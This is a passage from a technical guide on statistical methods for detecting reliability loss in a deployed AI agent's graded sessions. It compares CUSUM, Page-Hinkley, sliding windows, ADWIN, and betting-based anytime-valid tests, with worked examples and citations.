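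### What the optimality theorems promise

Textbooks often call the cumulative sum optimal. The claim goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, who judged an alarm rule by its delay in the least favourable case. Suppose the first changed session is number κ. Take the expected delay given everything that happened before κ, then choose the history and the change time that make it longest:

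$$\sup_{\kappa}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\kappa\!\left[(\tau-\kappa+1)^+ \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{\kappa-1}\right].$$

The best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules whose mean time to a false alarm is at least $B$. Lorden proved that the ratio of the worst-case delay under Page's rule to the smallest possible approaches 1 as $B$ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal for finite $B$ too. The delay under Page's rule is longest when the earlier history leaves the total at zero, so 9.5 days is also the worst-case delay.

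Lorden's analysis also shows that the delay is approximately $\ln B / I$, where $I$ is the average score per session after the change. With $I = 0.0021$ and $B = 70{,}000$, the formula gives 5,300 sessions, or 27 days, nearly three times the true delay. The approximation holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and for a loss this small the terms it neglects are large. The error would matter less if the loss were larger. At a rate of 15%, the average score per session is almost six times higher on a chart designed for that rate.

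The theorems assume that sessions are independent, with one fixed failure rate before the change and another afterwards. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* states the same condition when it extends the result to continuous time. The theorems also assume that the operator knows both rates and that the change is sudden and permanent. The best rule also depends on how delay is measured. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, measured the average delay given that no false alarm had occurred, and arrived at a different, nearly optimal rule. Mousavi and Reynolds add that if the change arrives during monitoring, a chart designed for $p_1$ is optimal for a slightly different rate, and conclude that the operator need not choose $p_1$ very precisely.

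### Losses of the wrong size

Operators don't know in advance how much worse an agent will get. The table gives the mean number of days to an alarm for the p-chart and for two cumulative sums. The first cumulative sum is designed for a rise to 12% and uses the scores above. The second is designed for a rise to 15% and scores +7 for a failure and −1 for a success, with a threshold of 108 points.

| True failure rate | p-chart | CUSUM designed for 12% | CUSUM designed for 15% |
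|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (false alarms) | 343 | 350 | 343 |
| 11% | 84 | 31 | 54 |
| 12% | 27 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 15% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Designing the chart for too small a loss delays detection by hours, while designing it for too large a loss delays detection by days or weeks. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose the design size: the smallest change worth catching, the most likely change, or the change with the worst consequences if missed. Given these delays, the smallest is the natural choice for an agent. Defaults from other fields can suit agents poorly. The software described in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) accepts either two failure rates or an odds ratio, and its hospital example looks for a doubling of the odds. For the example agent, that would be a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 18%, so a chart with this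 setting would detect a two-point loss even later than the right-hand column shows.

The p-chart detects a rise in the failure rate to 20% about as quickly as the cumulative sum does. It is also worth keeping with the cumulative sum, as with the EWMA, because a single outage day with 60 failures can add 340 points to the sum and set off an alarm.

The CUSUM's advantage over the p-chart is smaller when reliability declines slowly, although JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software help page, recommends the method for gradual drift. In the forty-day climb from 10% to 12%, the failure rate doesn't pass 11.1% until day 23, and the total tends to fall until then. Stepping the Markov chain forward with a rate that rises a little each day gives an alarm about 30 days after the climb begins, when the agent fails roughly 11.5% of its sessions. The p-chart needs nearly 50 days. The delay harms users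 less than its length suggests, because the agent fails few extra sessions early in the climb. By the time of the alarm, it has failed around 50 extra graded sessions, compared with 38 after the sudden loss.

### Searching over every size of loss

The standard remedy for an unknown loss is the generalised likelihood ratio. Instead of fixing $p_1$, the operator tries every possible starting point for the change and, for each one, uses the failure rate that fits the sessions since then best. If the latest $n$ sessions contain $f$ failures, and $f/n$ is above $p_0$, their score is

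$$f \ln\frac{f}{n p_0} + (n-f)\ln\frac{n-f}{n(1-p_0)}.$$

The alarm depends on the highest score over all $n$. A day with 40 failures in 200 sessions scores 8.9, and ten days with 240 failures in 2,000 score 4.2, so one rule can respond to a sharp loss or a slow accumulation. The rule also estimates the size and date of the loss. *Change Detection Algorithms* notes that this calculation has no simple running form like Page's, so it requires past data. This is a minor problem for an operator with daily counts, because there is only one candidate starting point to check per day. The main drawback is a higher threshold, since a search over many rates and dates finds more chance patterns. The chapter suggests limiting the search to losses above a minimum size, which removes some of these patterns.

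Another option in the same chapter is to average the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible rates. But running the two cumulative sums from the table side by side is probably enough for one agent. Together they give at most twice as many false alarms as one alone. Raising the thresholds by about 27 and 11 points restores the original interval between false alarms, and adds 1.7 days to the delay in detecting a rise to 12% and 0.3 days for a rise to 15%.

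### A wrong baseline and linked sessions

Errors in $p_0$ matter more than errors in $p_1$. Suppose the operator believes that the healthy agent fails 10% of its sessions, but the true rate is 10.67%, a difference of one standard error for a ten-day baseline. The cumulative sum designed to detect a 12% failure rate then gives a false alarm every 58 days instead of every 350. The EWMA has a similar weakness.

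In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) developed a chart that doesn't need the baseline failure rate. After each session, it splits the record at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether the later part has too many failures. The test depends only on how the failures are distributed between the two parts. They set the thresholds using a million simulated streams with a 50% failure rate, where false alarms are most frequent, so false alarms should be less frequent at other rates. With a target of 500 sessions between false alarms, the chart went 529 or 589 sessions between them at a 10% failure rate, depending on how much it smoothed its statistics. They report that in simulations it performed comparably to a cumulative sum given the true failure rates before and after the change.

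That is impressive, but a false alarm every 500 sessions means one every two and a half days for the example agent, which no team would accept. The method also needs data from a period when the agent was working well. If the agent gets worse in its first week, the test has little earlier data to compare against.

The other main assumption is that sessions fail independently. Mousavi and Reynolds studied a process with a 1% failure rate and a cumulative sum that should give a false alarm every 29,249 observations on average. A correlation of 0.05 between successive results cut this to 18,465, and a correlation of 0.10 cut it to 12,661. They recover some of the lost efficiency with a score that also depends on whether the previous observation failed. Agent failures could easily be correlated, for instance when a broken tool spoils several sessions in a row. Xie therefore suggests looking for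 a change in how each score depends on the past, which would require a model of that dependence before monitoring begins.

### Page-Hinkley, the same chart under another name

Machine-learning engineers often meet this procedure as the Page-Hinkley test, a common tool for detecting "concept drift", their term for changes in the data or in the relation that a model has learned. The test adds up how far each value exceeds its normal mean $\mu_0$ plus an allowance $K$, and gives an alarm when the running sum has risen more than $H$ above its lowest point:

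$$U_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T}(X_i-\mu_0-K) \;-\; \min_{1\le j\le T}\sum_{i=1}^{j}(X_i-\mu_0-K) > H.$$

Franck and colleagues point out that the Page-Hinkley test is mathematically equivalent to Page's total with a floor at zero. Subtracting the lowest point so far has the same effect as restarting the total there. The cumulative sum for the example agent is a Page-Hinkley test on failures scored 0 or 1, with $\mu_0 = 0.10$, $K = 0.011$ and $H = 22.2$. These settings are equivalent to dividing the agent's point scores and alarm threshold by nine.

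The two traditions choose their settings differently. Quality engineers choose $H$ to get the average run length they want, which depends on how much the process varies. Franck and colleagues complain that the literature on concept drift contains "little to no discussion of the process variation". An agent that normally fails 30% of its sessions has results with more than twice the variance of the agent above. If an operator reuses the settings above for it and changes only $\mu_0$, the chart gives a false alarm about once a month instead of once a year, so a software library's default settings can't be right for both agents.

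Franck and colleagues also could not tell how an analyst should use the forgetting factor that some descriptions of Page-Hinkley include. This factor gives more weight to recent data, and one software library sets it to 0.9999 by default. They disagree with another claim in the Page-Hinkley literature, that the test requires normally distributed data, because statisticians have developed cumulative sums for many other distributions, including the pass-or-fail data used here.

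### Monitoring predicted probabilities

Franck and colleagues developed a cumulative sum chart for models that attach a probability to each prediction. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The chart scores each outcome by how much more likely it is under a specified kind of miscalibration than under the model's stated probability. It then keeps a running total of the scores that, as in Page's method, cannot fall below zero. An operator could use the chart on an agent that estimates its own chance of success, or enter an expected failure rate for each session to account for task difficulty.

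Because the probability differs from case to case, no single threshold keeps the risk of a false alarm constant, so the chart recalculates its limit at each step. It simulates several thousand outcomes, assuming the stated probabilities are right, and adds their scores to simulated totals that have not yet raised an alarm. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen fraction α of the new totals exceeds it. At α = 0.005, which should give a false alarm every 200 steps on average, the simulated averages ranged from 205 to 234 steps. Once the predictions were miscalibrated, the chart took an average of 14 to 43 steps to raise an alarm. These delays are best cases, because the chart in those tests was always set to detect exactly the miscalibration that had occurred.

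The demonstration with real images is more informative. Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals, but removed all aeroplanes and birds from its training data. They then gave it 3,500 images without aeroplanes or birds, followed by 4,000 images, half of which showed one or the other. With α set at 0.00001 per image, the chart gave no alarm during the first 3,500 images and gave one at image 3,533, the 33rd after the change. The change was large and abrupt. They acknowledge that in practice unfamiliar objects would more likely appear intermittently and take longer to detect. They had also used data from the monitoring phase to calibrate the predictions, to ensure that the chart started in control.

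Four versions of the chart were run on the same images. One tested for events happening more often than predicted and another for predictions that were too extreme, and both detected the change. The two that tested for the opposite faults never gave an alarm. An operator who can't predict the direction of a failure has to run several versions and apply the usual correction for multiple charts.

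## Sliding windows and the choice of their length

The simplest way to pool several days of grades is to average them over a sliding window, which holds the most recent block of sessions or days and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. The average weights every session in the window equally and ignores the rest, so it is easier to explain to a team than a cumulative sum. The operator has to choose only the window's length.

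For the customer-service agent with 200 graded sessions a day, the failure rate over $W$ days has a standard error of $2.12/\sqrt{W}$ percentage points. This is 0.80 points for one week and 0.40 for four, so halving the error takes four times as much data. But a long window keeps old sessions after the agent has changed. A week after the failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, the expected rate over a four-week window is only 10.5%.

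### The smallest loss a window can show

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives a lower limit on the losses that a window can reliably detect. Suppose the window contains $n$ independent results. The healthy agent succeeds with probability $p_0$ and the worse one with probability $p_1 = p_0 - d$, and a single result has standard deviation $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. The alarm comes when the window's success rate falls below some limit $k$. Let $z_q$ be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the limit has to be

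$$k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt n}.$$

Once every result in the window comes from the worse agent, the window's success rate varies around $p_1$. It falls below $k$ with probability at least β only if $k$ is at least $z_\beta\sigma_1/\sqrt n$ above $p_1$. Combining the two conditions gives

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Şenol applied this to conversations of 100 turns in which a program graded every turn. With 80% accuracy, a 20-turn window, a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop in one conversation is about 0.24, from 80% to 56%. Pooling six conversations at the same turn gives $n = 120$ and reduces the smallest detectable drop to 0.10, and pooling 18 reduces it to 0.05.

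The figure for one conversation is slightly optimistic, because 20 results are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. An exact binomial test at the 5% level signals a drop only when there are 12 or fewer successes, and the drop must be about 0.27 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The detectors that Şenol simulated needed drops of about 0.5 in a single conversation.

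Those figures also apply only to a monitor that checks once. Dividing the 5% among 67 checks, one for each turn from 34 to 100, raises the three drops to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09.

The example agent's failure rate of 10% means less noise per session, but the loss is much smaller. Solving the inequality for $n$ with a loss of two points gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.300 + 0.842\times 0.325}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}470$$

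sessions, or just over a week of grading. An operator who checks every day needs a stricter level. At the p-chart's daily risk of 0.0029, $z_{1-\alpha}$ rises from 1.645 to 2.76 and the requirement roughly doubles, to about 3,030 sessions or 15 days. An agent with only 20 graded sessions a day would need ten weeks for the single test and five months for the stricter one. Pooling several customers' copies of the same agent would shorten that, as long as the change affects all of them.

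### How old sessions delay the alarm

The bound describes a window that contains only changed sessions, and filling one takes time. If the failure rate jumps by $d$ percentage points, a window of $W$ days with $k$ changed days in it has an expected rise of $dk/W$. At the stricter level the alarm limit is $2.76 \times 2.12/\sqrt W$ points above the baseline, so the expected rate reaches it after

$$k = \frac{5.86\sqrt W}{d}\ \text{days},$$

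provided this is no more than $W$. The table gives the smallest loss that each window detects with 80% probability once it is full, and the time its expected rate takes to reach the stricter limit.

| Window | Sessions | Smallest loss, one test at 5% | Smallest loss, 0.29% per check | Days to limit after jump to 12% | Days to limit after jump to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 5.7 points | 8.1 points | not reached | not reached |
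| 3 days | 600 | 3.2 | 4.6 | not reached | 2.0 |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 2.1 | 3.0 | not reached | 3.1 |
| 14 days | 2,800 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 28 days | 5,600 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 6.2 |

A window marked "Not reached" can still detect the loss, but only if the agent happens to fail more often than expected. At a failure rate of 12%, a full seven-day window has about a 40% chance of being over its limit on any given day. Based on the table, the best choice seems to be the shortest window that can reliably show the smallest loss worth catching, since extra length delays every alarm. For a two-point loss, that is two weeks.

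Gradual decline leads to a different calculation. If the failure rate climbs by $s$ points a day, the window's average lags behind today's rate by about $sW/2$. The mean squared error of the window as an estimate of today's rate is therefore roughly

$$\left(\frac{sW}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{4.5}{W},$$

where 4.5 is the variance of one day's failure rate in squared percentage points. This is smallest when $W^3 = 9/s^2$. In the forty-day climb from 10% to 12%, $s$ is 0.05 and the best window is about 15 days. If the decline were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long.

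Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, reach the same two-thirds power for a harder problem. Their router learns from recent graded requests which of several models should handle each new one. They bound its prediction error by a sampling term, which shrinks with the square root of the window length, plus the sum of all changes inside the window. Grading a larger share of requests also shrinks the sampling term, so it allows a shorter window.

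In their simulation of 4,800 artificial requests with two sudden changes, a router using the latest 700 requests achieved 97.6% of the best possible result, as did one using the entire history. A router that stopped learning after the first 400 requests achieved 96.9%. In a separate sweep of window lengths, very short and very long windows did worse, but a wide range in between performed about equally well. The choice between a 12-day and a 16-day window therefore probably matters little.

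*PromptOps* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the prompt of a language-model grader when the grader's recent performance deteriorates. It compared a 20-observation window and a sensitive threshold with a 50-observation window and an insensitive one. For one rewriting method, the short, sensitive setting limited the rise in error after a shift, while the grader recovered more slowly under the long, insensitive setting. For another method, neither setting was consistently better. Because the window and the threshold changed together, the comparison can't show how much the window's length mattered.

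### Sessions, days and whole weeks

An operator can define the window as the last 1,400 sessions or the last seven days. A fixed number of sessions keeps the noise constant, so the same limit always applies, but the period covered changes with traffic. If the number of graded sessions per day doubles, 1,400 sessions cover three and a half days instead of seven. With a fixed number of days, the noise varies, so the operator has to recalculate the limit from the actual number of sessions, as on a p-chart. The rate should then be total failures divided by total sessions. Averaging the seven daily rates would give each session on a 50-session Sunday four times the weight of a session on a 200-session weekday.

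Either kind of window has to fill before it can be trusted. One of Şenol's monitors could not give an alarm before turn 40, which was after the first scheduled change.

The main reason to count in days is that a window of whole weeks always contains the same mix of weekdays and weekends. Suppose the operator grades 200 sessions every day, and the agent fails 9% of them on weekdays and 12.5% at weekends, when customers bring harder problems. Any seven-day window has an expected failure rate of 10%. A ten-day window contains two, three or four weekend days, so its expected rate varies between 9.7% and 10.4% even if the agent hasn't changed. This 0.7-point range is a third of the loss the operator is looking for. For the same reason, a 28-day window is better than a 30-day one, and a baseline period of whole weeks is also better.

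The model's own performance may follow a weekly cycle. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute 20% of the variance in its average score to daily and weekly cycles, with a combined swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weekly averages hardly changed, and they found no long-term drift. They suggest the cycles may arise because providers cut computation when their servers are busy, but they did not test this. They advise collecting data over one or more full weeks.

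The advice is sound, but the evidence for the cycles is weaker than it looks. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.0068 even if performance never changed. Tschisgale and Wulff report periodic components with a combined variance of 0.0014, or 20.3% of the total variance, which makes the total 0.0069. Sampling noise therefore accounts for nearly all of the total. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies separately at a 5% significance threshold, so about four should pass by chance, and they found six peaks.

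*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran an agent system based on GPT-4.1 over five days that included a weekend. The system responded faster at the weekend, but the average quality of its results stayed about the same. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation. Five days of data are too few to establish or rule out a weekly cycle. For now, changes in what users ask for are a better reason to use windows of whole weeks than changes in the model.

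### Overlapping windows are not separate tests

A 14-day window that moves forward one day at a time shares 13 of its days with the previous window. If the days are independent, two windows of length $W$ that start $h$ days apart have a correlation of $1 - h/W$, which is 0.93 for consecutive 14-day windows. An alarm on Tuesday after one on Monday therefore adds almost no evidence.

The overlap between windows also changes the false-alarm rate. If each check has a 0.0029 risk of a false alarm, checking separate fortnightly blocks gives one false alarm every 343 fortnights on average, or about 13 years. Checking a 14-day window every day would give one every 343 days if the checks were independent. A normal approximation that allows for the overlap gives roughly one episode every 1,000 days, with about three days of alarms in each. Daily checking therefore produces about five times as many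 false-alarm episodes as fortnightly checking. Dividing the permitted risk by the number of checks, as in the 67-look calculation, is safe but stricter than necessary.

At that false-alarm rate, the 14-day window detects the jump to 12% about as fast as a cumulative sum, which takes 12 days. It is slower to detect a jump to 15%, taking more than four days compared with a little over three for the cumulative sum.

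Separate blocks can understate a change that falls across a boundary. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate interactive video, measured the decline in image quality with three-second windows. On average, the results from overlapping and separate windows differed by only 3–7%. But in the most extreme case, a sudden collapse fell across two neighbouring blocks, and the drift score was 0.468 with separate blocks and 0.674 with overlapping windows. The overlapping windows included every separate block, so their maximum could never be lower. For the same reason, overlapping windows produce more false alarms on a healthy agent.

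### Comparing two windows

So far the baseline rate has been a known number. If the operator has no trustworthy baseline, the recent window can be compared with an older one, but then both rates contain sampling noise. The difference between them has variance

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

When two windows are the same size, the difference between their estimates has twice the variance of a single window's estimate. A single 5% test for the two-point loss then needs about 3,000 sessions in each window, which means comparing 15 days with the previous 15. A longer reference window reduces the number of recent sessions needed, to about 2,070 with 28 older days and about 1,470 with an unlimited reference.

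*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), an evaluation of drift detectors, describes KSWIN (Kolmogorov–Smirnov windowing), which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores in the two windows. If the operator grades sessions on a scale from 0 to 1, this can reveal that results have split into very good and very bad ones even though the average stayed the same. With pass-or-fail grades, the largest gap equals the difference between the two failure rates, so the test adds nothing to a comparison of those rates.

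A two-window test can raise false alarms on cyclic data if its windows contain different parts of the cycle. *FLAME* (2024), which handles drift in models trained across many separate devices, notes that KSWIN becomes too sensitive with large windows on periodic data and gives many false positives. For an agent with a weekly pattern, making each window a whole number of weeks long removes the most obvious source of these false alarms.

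### ADWIN, a window that sets its own length

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, avoids choosing a length in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the window grows while results are stable and shrinks when they change. After each new session, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the result to the window.
2. It considers every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and calculates the failure rate of each part.
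3. If any split has two rates that differ by more than a margin ε, it reports a change, discards the older part and tests what remains.
4. If no split does, it keeps everything and waits for the next session.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. With $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer sessions, $n$ in total, the version in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* is

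$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac1m = \frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}.$$

The operator chooses δ. Bifet and Gavaldà state two guarantees. If the true rate has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN discards data at a given step with probability at most δ. If the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose true rates differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN discards the older part with probability at least $1-\delta$.

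ADWIN is slow to detect small losses because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including ones far noisier than the example agent's. If δ is 0.05 and the agent has a healthy record of four weeks, $m$ can never exceed 5,600, so the margin never falls below 3.4 points. A two-point loss will therefore probably go undetected however long it lasts. With a healthy record of one year, the expected difference exceeds the margin about 27,000 sessions after the loss begins, or four and a half months.

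Bifet and Gavaldà also give a less cautious margin, which uses the observed variance $\hat\sigma^2$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\hat\sigma^2\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With the same year of data, this reduces the wait to about 44 days. The variance is easy to leave out by mistake. Şenol reports an ADWIN implementation that omitted it and never gave an alarm, although correcting the error did not change his conclusions.

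δ is also easy to misread because it applies to each step. At 0.05 and 200 sessions a day, the guarantee permits ten false cuts a day. The actual number is far lower because the margin is so cautious, so an operator can estimate how often to expect a false alarm by simulating a healthy agent, but not from δ alone.

Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a gap in the original proof. It treats the length of the window as fixed, but the length depends on the same random results that the algorithm is testing. They repair this by requiring the bound to hold for every possible window at once. For $T$ observations they set $\delta = 1/T^3$ in a slightly different margin,

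$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_0}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_1}},$$

and prove that on an unchanged stream ADWIN makes no cut at all with probability at least $1 - 2/T$. The price is high. Over a year of the example agent's 73,000 graded sessions, a change exactly at mid-year has to exceed 4.3 points before its expected size passes the margin by the end of December.

Their other results concern how closely the window's average follows the true rate. With $M$ sudden changes in $T$ observations, the total error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{MT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even when the changes are too small to detect, because a change too small to trigger a cut doesn't distort the average much. Under gradual drift, the window tends to grow to a length of order $s^{-2/3}$, the same power as in the calculation for a fixed window. These results make ADWIN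 more attractive as a running estimate of an agent's current reliability than as an alarm for small losses.

Even where adapting is the only goal, updating on a fixed schedule can work better than relying on a drift detector. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a system that forecasts demand for cloud computing, used several detectors to decide when to update the same forecasting model. ADWIN, Page-Hinkley and a third standard detector all left the average error at about 0.177, the same as never updating. Updating every eight steps reduced it to about 0.167. The developers of a rival detector ran this comparison, and the standard detectors might have done better with other settings.

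### A fixed baseline or a trailing one

The older window in a two-window comparison can stay fixed or move with the recent one. A fixed baseline is a healthy period that the operator chooses and keeps until there is a reason to replace it. A trailing baseline might be the 28 days before the latest seven. It adjusts to new conditions without upkeep, so it is tempting for an agent whose users and tools keep changing.

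A slow decline in reliability can go undetected when the baseline is a trailing window. The midpoints of a seven-day window and the 28 days before it are 17.5 days apart. In the forty-day climb, the failure rate rises by 0.05 points a day, so the expected difference between the two windows never exceeds 0.9 points, which is about one standard error of the difference. If the rise continued at that pace for 200 days, the agent would be failing 20% of its sessions and the difference would still be 0.9 points. Compared with a fixed baseline, the latest week would be almost ten points worse.

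A chart with a trailing baseline shows a sudden loss only temporarily. After the jump to 12%, the expected difference reaches two points on day seven, when the recent window is full. Worse sessions then start to enter the reference window too, and the difference falls to one point by day 21 and to zero by day 35. An operator who first checked the chart then would see nothing unusual, even though the fault is still there.

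Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare neighbouring year-long windows. They define the volatility of a credit-risk model's performance as the average absolute change from one year to the next. By that measure, a model that loses a point every year is as volatile as one that alternately gains and loses a point. They also define a version that counts only the years in which performance got worse, which would separate the two cases.

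Comparing each release of an agent with the previous one carries the same risk. Ten updates that each add 0.2 points to the failure rate look harmless individually, but together they cause the two-point loss. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, proposes testing each update on both a persistent set of tasks and a fresh one, and measuring how often two consecutive versions reach different types of outcome, such as answering or escalating. If the operator keeps the first version's outcomes on the persistent set, they can also compare later versions with the first.

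Fixed baselines err in the opposite direction, giving alarms when the agent has not become worse. When the shop starts selling abroad and customs questions raise the failure rate from 10% to 12%, the chart keeps giving alarms, although the agent handles every kind of question as well as before. A two-sided chart also gives an alarm when the agent improves. *RADE* similarly notes that a difference between versions on its own measure may be an improvement and only identifies requests to inspect.

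For a small, lasting loss, the fixed baseline is the better default, because a false alarm that somebody investigates does less harm than a decline that nobody sees. A trailing baseline detects slow declines better if there is a gap between it and the recent window. If four weeks separate the two windows, their midpoints are 45.5 days apart, and a lasting decline of 0.05 points a day produces a difference of 2.3 points. Operators can also run both comparisons. An alarm from the fixed baseline alone suggests a slow decline or an old fault, while an alarm from both suggests a recent change.

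The operator still has to replace the fixed baseline when the agent's work changes. In the shop's case, the operator can first check whether domestic sessions still fail at the old baseline rate of 10%. If they do, the new questions explain the rise, and the operator can calculate a new baseline from a few whole weeks of graded sessions that include those questions.

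## Guarantees when the data are checked continuously

An operator could skip control charts and test each day's failure rate against the baseline at the usual 5% level. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within $t$ days is

$$1 - 0.95^t,$$

which is 51% after two weeks and 99.4% after 100 days. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a software library for evaluating AI systems, uses this formula to explain why a fresh confidence interval every week is not a valid monitor.

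If each test pools all the data so far, successive tests share most of their sessions, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. But it still rises towards certainty, and a two-sided 5% test repeated on 100 successive days has about a 37% chance of a false alarm.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured false alarms on real grades. A language model repeatedly rescored a fixed set of answers that people had already labelled, producing streams of 240 scores. After each new score, a rolling test at the 5% level compared the latest scores with the baseline. Although nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams from the first dataset and 67% from the second. When Li changed the grader partway through, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

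### Two promises about false alarms

Control charts avoid this error by fixing the average time between false alarms. That is a weaker promise than it may sound. For a chart that averages 350 days, the chance of a false alarm within a year is

$$1 - e^{-365/350} \approx 0.65,$$

and within three years it is 96%. An anytime-valid test instead bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often somebody looks at it. If 100 operators with healthy agents each ran such a test at the 5% level, about 95 or more would never see a false alarm.

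The bound covers one run of the test. An operator who restarts it every month takes on a new 5% risk each time, and twelve restarts bring the yearly risk to as much as 46%.

An operator can also make a chart stricter. Limiting the chance of a false alarm in one year to 5% requires an average of about 7,100 days between false alarms. On the cumulative sum chart for the customer-service agent, each doubling of that interval delays detection by another 1.7 days, so the rise from 10% to 12% would take about 17 days to detect instead of 9.5. Even then, the chance of a false alarm would keep growing after the first year.

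### Betting against a healthy agent

Anytime-valid tests rest on a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each session, bets that it will fail. If the agent fails 10% of its sessions, fair odds are nine to one. Suppose the gambler always stakes 1/45 of the money in hand. A failure then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 and a success multiplies it by 0.978, which are the same likelihood ratios that the cumulative sum used. In general, with $x_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the wealth after $n$ sessions is

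$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(x_i - p_0)\bigr).$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.10 and $\lambda_i$, the size of the bet, is 0.222. The gambler may change $\lambda_i$ based on earlier results but has to choose it before seeing the next one. The formula also works for partial-credit grades between 0 and 1.

The table follows the gambler through a week in which the agent fails about 12% of its 200 graded sessions a day.

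| Day | Failures | Day's multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 2.29 | $2.29 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.82 | $1.89 |
| 3 | 28 | 3.45 | $6.53 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.52 | $9.94 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.55 | $5.44 |
| 6 | 27 | 2.81 | $15.30 |
| 7 | 25 | 1.87 | $28.59 |

Daily failures stay well below the p-chart's limit of 33, but by the end of the week the gambler has more than $20, which triggers the alarm at the 5% level.

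The threshold is 20 because the game is fair when the agent is healthy. The average multiplier is then 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0.978 = 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. Suppose the gambler decides to quit on reaching $20. No quitting rule can make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth is still at most $1, and at most one gambler in 20 can ever get there. This is Ville's inequality:

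$$P(W_n \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } n) \le \delta.$$

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-process as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth is an e-process for the hypothesis that the agent fails at most 10% of its sessions. Because the bound holds at any stopping time, an operator can check the wealth at any time and use its current value as a measure of the evidence against that hypothesis.

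The argument holds without identical sessions or a normal approximation, as long as the next session's chance of failure is at most 10% whatever has happened before. Correlated failures violate this condition even if the long-run rate is 10%. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.10 between successive results raises the 5% risk to 8% or 9%.

An error in the baseline does more damage. If a ten-day baseline is one standard error too low, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is about 40%.

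### Confidence sequences

The same game can estimate the failure rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run a separate game against every candidate rate $m$ between 0 and 1, each with fair odds for that rate. If a gambler makes a lot of money betting against 10%, then 10% is probably wrong. The rates that survive form the set

$$C_n = \{m : W_n(m) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

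The interval excludes the true rate only if the wealth of the gambler betting against that rate reaches $1/\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ over the entire time the monitor runs. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that older intervals, including those based on Hoeffding's inequality, are special cases of the same game with particular bets.

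Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. After two weeks of grading, an ordinary 95% interval for the example agent extends about 1.1 percentage points either side of the estimate. A standard 95% confidence sequence tuned for that point extends about 1.7 points either side, and at other times it is wider than it would be if tuned for them. In exchange, the 95% guarantee still holds if the operator checks the sequence every day and stops whenever the answer is clear enough.

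### E-detectors

A single gambler is slow to detect a change that comes late. The gambler's wealth typically shrinks by a third each day while the agent is healthy, so almost nothing is left to bet with after a long healthy period. Page's cumulative sum avoids the same problem because it cannot fall below zero.

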